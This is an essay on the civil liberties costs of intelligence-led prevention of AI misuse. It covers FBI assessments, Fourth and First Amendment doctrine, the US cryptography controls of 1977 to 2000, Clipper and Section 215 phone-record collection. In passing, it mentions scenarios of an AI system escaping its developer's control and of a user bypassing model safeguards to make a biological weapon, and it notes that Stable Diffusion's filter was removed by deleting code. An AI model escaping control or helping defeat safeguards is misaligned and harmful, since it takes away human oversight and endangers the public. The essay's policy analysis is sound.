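# Civil liberties costs of intelligence-led AI risk prevention

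## What intelligence-led prevention is and which rights it touches

Intelligence-led prevention means gathering and analysing information about people or organisations to stop harm before it happens. Police use it against burglars and drug traffickers, and security services use it against terrorists and spies. In the 2020s some governments and researchers have also come to favour it for artificial intelligence (AI), mainly to prevent misuse. Misuse means deliberately using AI to cause serious harm, such as by carrying out a cyberattack or making a weapon.

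The case for intelligence-led prevention begins with a limit of ordinary criminal law, which mostly acts after a crime has happened. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, accept later intervention as the sensible default because people who intervene later know more. A question about how to break into a computer network may come from a thief or from an engineer whose job is to secure it, and only what the person does next shows which. Anderljung and Hazell favour earlier intervention where later remedies are too weak, where the harm is large, and where some method can reduce misuse without restricting much ordinary use. They give chemical weapons as an example of a harm that is very hard to limit once an attack has begun.

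Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) concluded in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that the US government needs advance warning of AI threats. They examined how officials would find out in time about three scenarios: an AI system that escapes its developer's control, a foreign theft of a powerful model, and a user who bypasses a model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. Their proposals include regular interviews with staff at the leading developers, a hotline whose operators could recognise an AI emergency, and auditors inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. They require only that a threat be plausible, which is a normal standard for emergency planning but a very weak one for watching a particular person. Much of the civil liberties problem comes from this difference, because the threat may be real while nearly everyone in the surveillance files has nothing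 to do with it.

### From Kent to counterterrorism

*Intelligence-Led Policing* (Peterson, 2005), a monograph funded by the US Justice Department, traces the method to the police of Kent, in south-east England, who faced a sharp rise in burglary and car theft while their budget shrank. Senior officers believed that a small number of people committed a large share of the crimes. They passed less serious calls to other agencies, used the time saved to set up intelligence units, and went after the most active offenders. Crime in Kent fell by 24% over three years. Recorded crime was also falling across England and Wales for much of the 1990s, so it is uncertain how much of the drop the method caused.

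*Intelligence-Led Policing* (2017), a guidebook from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), sets out the routine that grew from this. Managers choose a priority, staff collect data on it, analysts look for patterns and write a report, and managers act on the report and say whether it was useful. For example, burglary records in a police database are data. An analyst who maps them may notice a cluster in one district, collect more data, and write an analysis, the "intelligence", that gives a senior officer enough to order surveillance of likely burglars.

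When a detective investigates a known crime, its place, time and victim limit whose records are worth having. An analyst trying to prevent a crime starts with a concern and a stock of records. Any further record might be useful, so limits on collection have to come from outside the method.

American police took up the approach after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when a national commission concluded that different agencies had held information about the plot and failed to share it. This went against a lesson of the 1970s, when, as Peterson recounts, abuses by police intelligence units led some departments to close them, and standards drawn up in 1976 required a "criminal predicate", a factual link to crime, before officers entered anyone in an intelligence file. The Department of Justice's *The Attorney General's Guidelines for Domestic FBI Operations*, issued in 2008, describe the Federal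 Bureau of Investigation (FBI) as both an intelligence agency and a police agency. They list uses for an investigation other than prosecution, few of which put the evidence before a jury: freezing assets, removing people from the country, recruiting double agents, and warning other agencies and private firms.

Under those guidelines the FBI may open an "assessment", a preliminary inquiry that needs an authorised purpose but no particular factual basis. GAO's *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026), a study by Congress's auditors, counted about 127,000 assessments opened and closed between 2018 and 2024. About 14% of those in the main category became investigations. That figure alone does not show abuse, since assessments are meant to sort tips and most tips should not lead to investigations. The choice of subjects is more troubling. According to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI gathered intelligence on reporters,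 religious orgs using 'assessment' authority* (2026), about 550 of the assessments concerned public officials, 180 concerned religious organisations or their members, 100 concerned news organisations or their members, and 50 had some link to university staff. Agents could use informants and physical surveillance. The bureau relies on its own staff to report breaches of the rules, and it told GAO that this probably undercounts them.

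### Where a watcher could look for AI misuse

An agency that wanted early warning of AI misuse could look in five places, and they yield very different data.

Large AI models need specialised chips. Sales records, export licences and location signals show who bought the chips and where they are. This information is mostly about companies, dealers and data centre owners. Many developers rent their compute (the processing power used to train and run models) from cloud providers, who know each customer's payment details and how much capacity the customer uses. A know-your-customer (KYC) check adds a verified identity to that record.

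Conversations with models provide the text of questions and answers, tied to an account, from anyone who uses the service. Published weights reveal far less. Weights are a model's trained parameters, and once a developer releases them, anyone can run and alter the model on a private machine. An observer can learn who published the model and perhaps who downloaded it, but little about what they did next. Anderljung and Hazell mention that users of an early version of the image generator Stable Diffusion could disable its safety filter by removing a few lines of code. The last source is information about researchers, including their funding, travel, foreign contacts and unpublished work, and whatever colleagues tell an interviewer or a hotline.

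None of these is both narrow and informative. Records of chip sales involve few private individuals but reveal almost nothing about what the buyer intends. Conversations reveal the most about intent, but collecting them also means collecting the medical worries, legal troubles and half-formed opinions of every other user. Anderljung and Hazell nonetheless see a use for logging what some models, such as those that design molecules, produce and for whom, because police could use the logs to prevent an attack or trace an attacker afterwards. They acknowledge that storing outputs raises privacy concerns and that matching text against them sometimes identifies the wrong source.

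### The rights at stake

Privacy is the right that intelligence-led prevention most obviously affects. The OSCE guidebook cites judgments against Russia in 2015 and Hungary in 2016, in which the European Court of Human Rights found violations because the authorities could intercept the communications of virtually anyone in the country. In Hungary, the executive alone ordered the interception, without any assessment of strict necessity.

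Freedom of speech includes the freedom to publish research. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that in extreme cases governments might consider secrecy orders on patents for dangerous AI discoveries. Such an order bars an inventor from describing the invention, even though the inventor has broken no law.

Freedom of association suffers when people face consequences for taking part. British police have held demonstrators, and even bystanders, inside a cordon until they gave their names and addresses. A United Nations expert criticised the practice for its chilling effect, meaning that people give up lawful activity because they fear surveillance or punishment. Such effects are hard to measure because they consist of things people did not do, such as joining a march or asking a question.

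Due process means that the state must have proper grounds for acting against a person and must give that person a chance to answer. Russian police arrested Sergei Shimovolos, a human rights campaigner, because his name was in a surveillance database, and the European Court of Human Rights held in 2011 that this violated his right to liberty. Anderljung and Hazell observe that detection often works best when its details stay secret, as with speed cameras. This secrecy also strains due process, because nobody can contest a rule without knowing what it is.

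Equal treatment is at risk whenever analysts use nationality or ethnicity in place of evidence. A force that searches travellers because they look foreign is engaging in ethnic profiling. The OSCE guidebook calls this ineffective as well as discriminatory, because a criminal group can recruit people who do not fit the profile.

Function creep, the use of data or powers for purposes other than the one that justified them, threatens all five rights. American states began setting up "fusion centres" in 2003 to pool information from many agencies, with terrorism as a leading concern. By 2005, according to Peterson, many covered all significant crimes, and some dealt with insurance fraud and cigarette smuggling. Peterson reports the wider remit as good practice, and for a police chief it may well be, but it exposes people in the database to uses beyond those that lawmakers first defended. A Council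 of Europe convention on data protection addresses this risk by requiring its member states to store personal data for specified purposes and to bar uses incompatible with them.

### The legal yardsticks

European courts judge an intrusion on rights by its proportionality. They check first that the measure has a basis in clear law, and then ask four things:

1. Does it serve a legitimate aim, such as public safety?
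2. Is it suitable, in the sense that it actually helps to achieve the aim?
3. Is it necessary, or would something less intrusive do as well?
4. Is the gain worth the cost to the people whose rights it limits?

The wording of the test varies, and the European Court of Human Rights covers much of it by asking whether a measure is "necessary in a democratic society". Bulk collection gathers records on a whole population, most of whom nobody suspects of anything. It fits the test badly because no one weighs the individual case before the collection starts. But in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the court accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk if independent authorisation and review accompany the process from beginning to end.

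Anderljung and Hazell offer some arithmetic for the weighing. Their "misuse-use tradeoff" is a product of four ratios:

(number of misuses ÷ number of legitimate uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

A result above one means that the harm the measure prevents outweighs the value it destroys. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one conversation in a million is a misuse, and that a monitor blocks 90% of misuses and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else. In each million conversations, it would block about one misuse and ten thousand innocent exchanges. It would break even if the average misuse did about 11,000 times as much harm as an ordinary conversation does good. Preventing a weapon that kills thousands would easily meet that threshold,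 provided the blocked conversation really would have led to the weapon. The formula also leaves out the other 990,000 conversations that the monitor read and let pass, so someone who thinks the reading itself is the injury will not accept the result.

American law has no single test of this kind. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and police normally need a warrant to conduct a search. The amendment does not stop a company from reading its own records. Under the third-party doctrine, people also generally lose constitutional protection for records they hand to a company. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to the telephone numbers a person dials in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Applied without exceptions, it would leave most of what chip sellers, cloud providers and AI companies know about their customers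 protected only by statutes Congress chose to pass.

The Court has since narrowed it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police conduct a search when they obtain records of the cell towers a phone has used. It went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. Police looking for the man who robbed a Virginia credit union had obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to produce location data for every phone within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery. Google eventually named three people. Macdonald (2026) writes in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* that such warrants reverse the logic of most investigations, since police begin with everyone in an area and work towards a suspect.

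The justices held, six to three, that obtaining the location data, even for a short period, was a search, even though Okello Chatrie had switched the location service on. The majority reasoned that location history is far more revealing than bank records, that users do not share it in any normal sense, and that it resembles the emails, photographs and documents people keep on Google's servers and regard as their own. Justice Alito, dissenting, would have applied the third-party doctrine because Chatrie had opted in. The majority sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether this particular warrant was valid. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that the ruling casts serious doubt on the doctrine for digital information generally, though it is unsettled how far the ruling applies to other data, such as search terms.

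By that reasoning, a log of someone's conversations with an AI model looks much more like a private document than a cheque, while an invoice for chips or rented compute looks like the records in *Miller*. The Court decided neither point in *Chatrie*, and finding that something is a search would only mean that the government ordinarily needs a warrant.

The First Amendment protects speech most strongly against prior restraint, a government order or permission requirement that stops speech before publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the government block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because officials had not met the heavy burden of justifying such an order. But in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Court said that a government at war might stop publication of troopships' sailing dates. Supporters of limits on dangerous AI research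 can argue that a recipe for a pathogen is similar. Surveillance that only discourages speech is harder to challenge. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) the Court rejected a challenge from people who said the Army's monitoring of civilian protest chilled their speech, because they showed no specific harm, present or threatened.

Measures as different as a phone-records programme and a chip tracker can be compared by asking five questions about each. Does it monitor suspects, a profession or everybody? What information does it collect, and how long is that information kept? What has it caught that would otherwise have been missed? Whom has it harmed, including people who were never charged? What restrains the people running it, whether a judge, a legislature, a technical limit or only their own rules? Three American precedents have a long enough record to answer all five: the controls on cryptography,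 the bulk collection of phone records and the China Initiative. For AI measures that are new or not yet in use, the answers about catches and harms are partly forecasts.

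## How the US government tried to control cryptography, 1977 to 2000

Cryptography scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. For most of its history, both sides had to share a secret key beforehand, and governments could afford to send keys to their embassies by courier. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University introduced public-key cryptography, which gives each person a public key that anyone can use to scramble a message and a matching private key that unscrambles it. This lets a bank and a customer who have never met communicate in secret.

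The idea alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government and protects the government's own. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, gives the agency's reasons. Foreign governments might adopt codes the NSA could not break, or realise that their existing ones were weak. They might also learn something that helped them attack American codes, which stayed in use for decades. These fears were reasonable, but they concerned a branch of mathematics, and the people who could spread it were a few dozen academics whom nobody suspected of disloyalty.

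### Researchers and their papers

In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a symposium that included more of it. Meyer warned that articles on encryption fell under export controls, the laws that require permission to send certain goods, software or knowledge abroad or to foreign nationals. He wrote that the IEEE and its authors might face prosecution. He gave only a home address, but reporters at the journal *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency's director denied any attempt to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

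The letter still had an effect. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) recounts that Hellman had already asked the NSA which topics to avoid, and its staff would not tell him. Stanford's lawyer now advised that publishing was legal. He promised that the university would defend Hellman in court, but said it could not go to jail for him. He also recommended that two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, not present their own papers, because a long prosecution would be harder on a young researcher than on a tenured professor. The students wanted to go ahead, but changed their minds after talking to their families. They stood on the stage while Hellman spoke for them. The government took no action against anyone.

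In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him not to disclose the device's principles to anyone but federal agents, and told him that he risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he did. Officials did not tell him why, when the order would end or how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. The government withdrew both orders within the year, after protests and press coverage.

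A 1951 law required the Patent Office to impose a secrecy order whenever a defence agency asked. Landau, in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, put the number of new orders in the 1980s at about 350 a year and described one from January 1987. At the Army's request, the Patent Office ordered three Israeli scientists to keep secret a method for proving one's identity without revealing a password. They had done the work in Israel with Israeli money and had lectured on it in three parts of the world the previous summer. After American colleagues telephoned the NSA and a *New York Times* reporter began asking questions, officials rescinded the order within two days. The scientists believed the NSA had intervened on their behalf. An inventor without contacts at Bell Labs would have had much less chance of a quick correction.

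The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, first wanted a law restricting cryptographic research, like the one that makes nuclear weapons data secret from the moment someone produces it. Congress had no interest in passing one, and such a law would also have been constitutionally doubtful. *Regulating Contested Reality*, published in Technology's Stories, reports that by 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that the arms export rules were unconstitutional when applied to publications. Inman turned to persuasion instead. At his urging, the American Council on Education, a universities' association, formed the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's own lawyer.

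The group considered compulsory review of papers and rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed. It proposed a voluntary system instead, in which authors could send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return them promptly and, as far as it could, explain any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a five-member committee, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, and could ignore the outcome. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He thought businesses were in more danger from electronic spying than the NSA was from open research, and he expected the voluntary system to become compulsory.

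The NSA's review of cryptography papers changed very few of them. Wallerstein counted about 46 submissions by 1982 and Landau counted 35, but both report that the NSA raised concerns about only two. By 1988, according to Landau, the total had passed 500, and the agency would say only that it had requested changes in "a small number". At least one researcher had withheld work at the agency's request. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) reports no apparent long-term chilling effect, though Landau met computer scientists who felt one. The council also describes the review as still running in 1996, whereas Inman recalled that it lasted about a decade and "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. The review may have formally continued after most authors stopped submitting papers.

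Whether it prevented any harm is doubtful. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip past, and one already had. Before 1977 the agency reviewed a grant application from Ron Rivest of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to the National Science Foundation, the government's main funder of basic science. Rivest used the money to help develop RSA, the first practical public-key system and later a foundation of internet security. The reviewers were competent, but they could not predict what the research would produce. In an internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, the agency laments that the proposal was too general for them to see the threat.

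The agency had more success with research funding and technical standards. The Office of Naval Research promised to coordinate grants with it. The agency also offered to take over funding for the work of Leonard Adleman, another of RSA's inventors, but he refused for fear that his results would become secret. It also influenced the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher the government issued in 1977 that banks then used widely. Each extra bit in a cipher's key doubles the number of possible keys, so a longer key is harder to guess. The NSA pressed IBM, the designer, to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56, which left 1/256 as many keys to try as 64 bits would have. Yet the National Research Council found that other changes the NSA suggested probably strengthened the cipher against an attack that few outsiders then knew about. *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992) contains the agency's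 written answers to a newspaper's questions, in which it flatly denied weakening the standard. The declassified history makes that denial hard to accept with regard to the key length.

### Software as a munition

The compulsion Davida feared came in a different form. The government stopped trying to review papers but kept strong encryption software on its list of munitions, alongside guns and missiles, so anyone who wanted to send it abroad needed a licence. Publishing software on the internet is nearly the same as exporting it, because people abroad can download it.

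In 1991 a programmer named Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that brought public-key encryption to ordinary email. He wrote in the *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann* that he released it because a Senate bill had called for manufacturers to give the government access to encrypted messages, and he wanted the public to have the tool first. Someone posted PGP to an internet discussion network, and it spread around the world. The US Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years, and a grand jury took up the case. In November 1994, by his account, officers at Dulles airport near Washington questioned him about it and refused his repeated requests for a lawyer.

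Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging anyone or giving a reason. In *Zimmermann case dropped*, The Irish Times quoted one of them advising anyone planning to put encryption on the internet to check with the State Department first. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, pointed out in *Victory for Zimmermann, Fundamental Privacy Issues Remain* (1996) that dropping the case left other programmers as exposed as before. Zimmermann had spent three years under threat of prison. A trial might have settled whether posting code was an export, but without one the law remained as vague as before.

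Three other people sued the government. One was Phil Karn, an engineer, who asked the State Department whether he could export a textbook containing encryption source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Officials told him that the book could be exported freely, but they classified a floppy disk with essentially the same code as a defence article. In 1996 a federal judge in Washington dismissed his challenge. The judge assumed that the code was speech but found that the government was regulating what the code could do, not the ideas in it, and that courts had no power to review its place on the munitions list. After the rules changed, an appeals court sent the case back without deciding the free speech question.

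Daniel Bernstein had more success, for a while. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked whether he could publish it. The State Department replied that he needed a licence for the program, instructions in English and even the academic paper explaining the method. He sued in 1995, and the trial judge ruled that source code is speech. A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel agreed, two to one, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), comparing a cryptographer's code to a mathematician's equations.

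The government had argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine directly. The majority answered that people do read source code, and that a computer cannot run it until another program translates it. They also rejected the broader idea that expression loses constitutional protection if it has any function at all. They condemned the licensing system as a prior restraint. Officials could refuse a licence on a standard as loose as "national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide, but the limit did not apply if they referred an application to the president, and a rejected applicant could not go to court. The majority therefore objected partly to missing safeguards, which leaves open whether a system with short deadlines, clear criteria and quick access to a court might survive.

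That ruling is not settled law, though it is often quoted as if it were. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government then rewrote its rules, and the court sent the case back without deciding it. Bernstein lost in 2003 because he no longer had standing, meaning an injury concrete enough to sue over, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

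Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on the website for his course on computers and the law. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he worried that the rules might even stop him admitting foreign students to the class. The trial judge held that code was mainly functional and rejected his claim. The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in April 2000, holding in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. It said national security might still outweigh that protection and sent the case back for the trial court to consider the new rules. The decision still stands, but it binds federal courts in only four states and does not settle how much regulation of code the First Amendment allows. People also dispute whether an AI model's weights, which nobody can read as prose or as a program, count as speech at all.

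### Clipper and built-in access

By 1992 the telephone company AT&T was planning to sell an encrypted phone to the mass market. The FBI feared that court-approved wiretaps would soon pick up only noise. In April 1993 the White House proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would give phone users strong encryption and give the government a spare key. This arrangement, called key escrow, worked as follows:

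1. During manufacture, each chip received a serial number and its own secret key. Officials split a copy of that key in two and lodged one part with an agency of the Commerce Department and the other with an office of the Treasury. Neither part was of any use alone.
2. When two people began a secure call, their phones agreed on a new key for that call and used it to scramble the conversation.
3. The chip locked the call's key with its own secret key. It sent the result ahead of the conversation in a block of data, along with its serial number and a short checksum for detecting errors and tampering.
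4. The receiving chip tested the checksum and refused to work if the block failed.
5. Police with legal authority for a wiretap opened the block with a key common to all Clipper chips and read the serial number. They then obtained both parts of that chip's secret key, recovered the call's key and listened.

Supporters could fairly argue that Clipper gave police no new right to listen. Courts had authorised wiretaps for decades, and Clipper would have let police keep carrying out those orders while protecting callers from everyone else. Because the key was split, no official could listen alone. But the cipher was secret, so outsiders could not check it, and a careful criminal could buy something else because adoption was voluntary. The government adopted the standard in February 1994, although nearly every written comment it received opposed the plan.

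A few months later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that determined users could use the government's strong cipher without giving the government access. The checksum was only 16 bits long, giving 65,536 possible values, so someone could generate false blocks by trial and error until one passed. The other phone would accept the call, but police who opened the block would find nothing they could use. The flaw removed much of the reason for building the chip, though it did not expose callers to eavesdroppers. Few private customers had wanted the chip anyway. Officials tried several softer versions, including a 1995 proposal to ease exports of software with keys of up to 64 bits if a third party held a copy of the key, but none was widely adopted.

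When police chiefs and ministers called for built-in access again in the 2010s, Harold Abelson and fourteen other specialists, including Blaze, Diffie and Landau, replied in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). They argued that an access system would prevent good practices such as discarding each key after use, and would add complexity that made mistakes harder to find. They also warned that stored keys would become a target for attackers, and that a company that opened its product to one government would struggle to refuse another.

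The 2024 intrusions by Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers that US officials link to the Chinese state, gave that argument a real example. A 1994 law requires American telephone companies to build their networks so that police can wiretap calls. The hackers entered several of those networks, stole call records in bulk and listened in on some people in politics and government. The FBI confirmed in November 2024 that they had also copied information about court-ordered surveillance, which could show a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the US was watching. Federal cybersecurity officials then recommended encrypted messaging apps, the kind the FBI had long complained about.

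The Salt Typhoon hackers appear to have entered through ordinary weaknesses in the carriers' equipment, and they reached a wiretap system rather than a store of escrowed keys. The breach therefore does not prove that every access system must fail, and a smaller, better-guarded one might have kept the hackers out. But the carriers had three decades and strong reasons to secure their wiretap systems, so people who propose hidden or official access to other technology, including AI chips, have to explain why their systems would be more secure.

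### Why the controls gave way

The NSA said in 1992 that it approved over 90% of the cryptographic products the State Department referred to it, but that figure leaves out products that companies weakened in advance or never submitted. For most of the 1990s, software with keys longer than 40 bits generally needed an individual export licence. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit one. Many companies did not want to maintain separate domestic and export versions, so the export limit also weakened the products Americans bought. Vendors told the National Research Council that they suppressed criticism because the same officials would decide their next licence.

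Foreign suppliers did not have to wait. By June 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. A buyer in Frankfurt could buy strong encryption anyway, so the American rules mainly kept American companies from making the sale. Online shopping and banking were growing quickly by then and needed encryption that customers could trust.

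The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), written by a committee that Congress had requested in 1993, made the most influential case for change. It concluded that wider use of cryptography would do the country more good than harm, and recommended that the government gradually relax export controls but not abolish them. Thirteen of the committee's sixteen members held security clearances and, unlike the Study Group of 1980, had heard the secret evidence, so officials could not easily reply that the committee would think differently if it knew what they knew.

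President Clinton moved most encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department in December 1996. New rules in January 2000 let companies export retail products of any key length to most of the world after a single technical review. Anyone could post open source code online without asking permission, provided they emailed the government the web address or a copy. In 2021 the Commerce Department dropped this notification requirement for code using standard methods but kept it for unusual ciphers. Under a notification requirement, the government learns what code is being published but can't forbid it, and the power to forbid publication was mostly what the programmer Bernstein had sued over.

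### What the government lost and what users gained

A State Department official made the government's strongest argument in the *Bernstein* litigation. He said that reading foreign messages had been valuable in war and peace, and that strong encryption would hide the plans of terrorists and drug smugglers as well as armies. The losses are difficult to check because an agency cannot list the messages it failed to read and keeps secret those it did read. Delaying the spread of strong encryption may have been very valuable to intelligence agencies, which could keep reading foreign ministries' messages for as long as the ministries used weak equipment.

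Inman, who is probably the best-placed witness, told Corrigan-Gibbs that the damage was smaller than he had feared. Encryption was widely available outside governments but there was little demand for it, so far less foreign traffic became unreadable than the NSA had projected. However, he was speaking of the early decades. Encryption has since become the default on phones and messaging services, and police with a valid warrant sometimes cannot read the data it covers.

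On the other side, encryption now protects nearly every purchase, bank transfer and password that crosses the internet. It has also protected people at risk of violence. Ball (1999), in *Letters to Phil from human rights groups*, told Zimmermann that one Guatemalan organisation used PGP to lock its databases every night, so that a death squad that raided the office could not read the names of witnesses. The export controls themselves left a security flaw that still exposed Americans fifteen years after the controls ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-strength keys, which were meant for foreigners in the 1990s and which engineers had never removed, and then break the encryption.

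Inman later gave more weight to protecting companies. Asked whether he would act the same way again, he said he would now want to know how quickly researchers could make good encryption available to protect companies as well as the government, and he cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter jet. The NSA had moved in the same direction, though not consistently. According to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), the agency began actively helping to secure private networks in the mid-1990s, but in the 2000s it promoted an algorithm that was insecure, at least against the agency's own eavesdroppers.

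Hellman came to believe that he had fought the NSA partly out of ego. A documentary about the atomic bomb disturbed him because the scientists who built the bomb had found reasons for doing what they already wanted to do. He said he would still have published most of his work, but that it could have been something as bad as nuclear weapons.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

People who oppose controls on AI often cite this history, and it does support them when the controls target information. PGP fitted on a floppy disk and ran on a home computer. MIT Press printed its entire source code in a $55 book that a reader could scan back into a working program. Once a developer publishes an AI model's weights, people can copy them just as freely, and a rule in one country does little about a copy in another.

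Training a frontier model, one at or near the most capable level of its time, takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make, in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. A government can count those chips and block their export. It had no comparable control over cryptographers, who needed little more than pencils and an ordinary computer. The failure of the encryption controls is therefore weak evidence against controls on AI hardware, but much stronger evidence against trying to recall a model after its release.

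Voluntary review of papers transfers less well to AI than its mild record in cryptography suggests. Wallerstein warned in 1982 that it depended on conditions that other sciences lacked: a field of a few dozen researchers publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, a reviewing agency that itself used and understood cryptography, and very few papers that caused a problem. One large AI conference now receives more than 20,000 submissions a year, and many of the people qualified to judge them work for the companies whose papers would be reviewed.

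The balance of benefit and harm could differ too. Encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, so its spread made the public safer even though some criminals used it. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would not protect its other users in the same way. But AI also finds software flaws for defenders to repair and helps scientists develop medicines. In 1977 the NSA was equally sure that it could see the danger in public cryptography, but it had not foreseen that businesses would soon need it. Inman learned this when he visited California to ask the researchers what they were doing.

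## The bulk collection of American phone records

The controls on cryptography affected a few dozen researchers and some software companies, but the NSA's next large programme inside the United States covered almost everyone who used a telephone. In October 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the agency to collect the country's phone records in bulk, and he kept renewing the order, citing a continuing emergency. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret to hear requests for national security surveillance, approved the programme under Section 215 of the Patriot Act.

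The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) is the fullest public account of the program. The board is a five-member federal agency that reviews counterterrorism measures for their effect on rights. Its members read classified files, questioned officials and watched a demonstration of the system at the NSA.

### What "relevant" came to mean

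A call record contains the two phone numbers and the date, time and length of the call, but not what anyone said. The NSA's copies also left out customers' names, and the companies removed the data showing which cell tower a phone had used. But officials could find a name in a reverse directory or with a subpoena, and the record of a call to a crisis line or a bankruptcy lawyer reveals something about the caller even if nobody hears the conversation.

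Each day certain phone companies sent the NSA nearly all their new records, most of them for calls within the United States. The agency kept the records for five years. The court renewed its orders about every ninety days and barred the companies from disclosing them.

Section 215 let the FBI obtain business records that were "relevant" to an authorised investigation. Government lawyers argued that the whole country's phone records were relevant because terrorists' calls were among them and analysts could find those calls only by searching all the records. The court accepted this argument, but no judge published an opinion explaining why until August 2013. The board's majority called the interpretation circular and unlimited. They also found that the records had no link to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them. In their view, the law covered records a company already held,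 not a daily supply of new ones, and it authorised the FBI to collect them, not the NSA.

The government's argument would apply to almost any large set of records. The big AI companies presumably have at least one customer who is planning to misuse AI, and by the same logic every customer's conversations would be relevant to finding that person.

### Three hops

Analysts could not browse the database freely. A search had to start from a "seed", usually a phone number, and one of 22 NSA officials first had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was associated with terrorism. In 2012 the agency used fewer than 300 seeds. From each one, software followed the calls outwards in a process called contact chaining. The board worked through an example in which every number has 75 contacts that have not already appeared:

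1. The first hop finds the 75 numbers in contact with the seed.
2. The second hop finds the contacts of those 75, which makes 75 × 75 = 5,625 numbers.
3. The third hop finds the contacts of those 5,625, which makes 75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 numbers.

The result depends heavily on how many contacts each person is assumed to have. With 40 each, the third hop reaches 64,000 numbers, and with 150 it reaches almost 3.4 million. Friends share contacts, so the chains overlap and the true total is smaller than simple multiplication gives. Busy numbers, such as a bank's helpline, raise the total because they connect thousands of strangers. NSA technicians removed some of these "high volume" numbers.

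From late 2012 the court let the NSA run the chains automatically and put the results in a separate database, the "corporate store". On the board's assumptions, 300 seeds would fill it with records involving more than 120 million numbers. Analysts could search it for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, without suspecting the number they searched, and the court's orders did not require a log of those searches. The suspicion test therefore limited searches of the first database but gave little protection to someone three calls away from a suspect.

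For years, the NSA failed to comply with even the first test. In early 2009 the government told the court that the NSA had been comparing each day's new records with an alert list of about 17,800 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which had met the standard. The board attributed such breaches to the system's size and complexity, and found no evidence of bad faith. The judges had relied on the NSA to describe a system that nobody at the agency fully understood.

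### What the records achieved

After the programme became public in 2013, intelligence officials listed 54 counterterrorism events in which it or a separate programme under Section 702 had "contributed to a success story". The phone records played a part in only twelve. The board examined those twelve and asked whether a narrower method would have done as well. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation.

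Officials often cited the case of Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The NSA first found him through an email intercepted under Section 702. The phone records then turned up a previously unknown number for his associate Adis Medunjanin, but the FBI already knew about Medunjanin and could have obtained Zazi's call records with a subpoena.

Only one case involved a suspect the authorities had not already identified. In 2007 the NSA told the FBI that a San Diego number had indirect links to a Somali militant group, al-Shabaab. The number belonged to Basaaly Moalin, a taxi driver, and a jury later convicted him of sending the group about $8,500. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit ruled on his appeal that the collection had been illegal, but it upheld his conviction because the phone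 records had not tainted the trial evidence. The court also said that officials' public claims about the importance of the phone data did not match the classified record.

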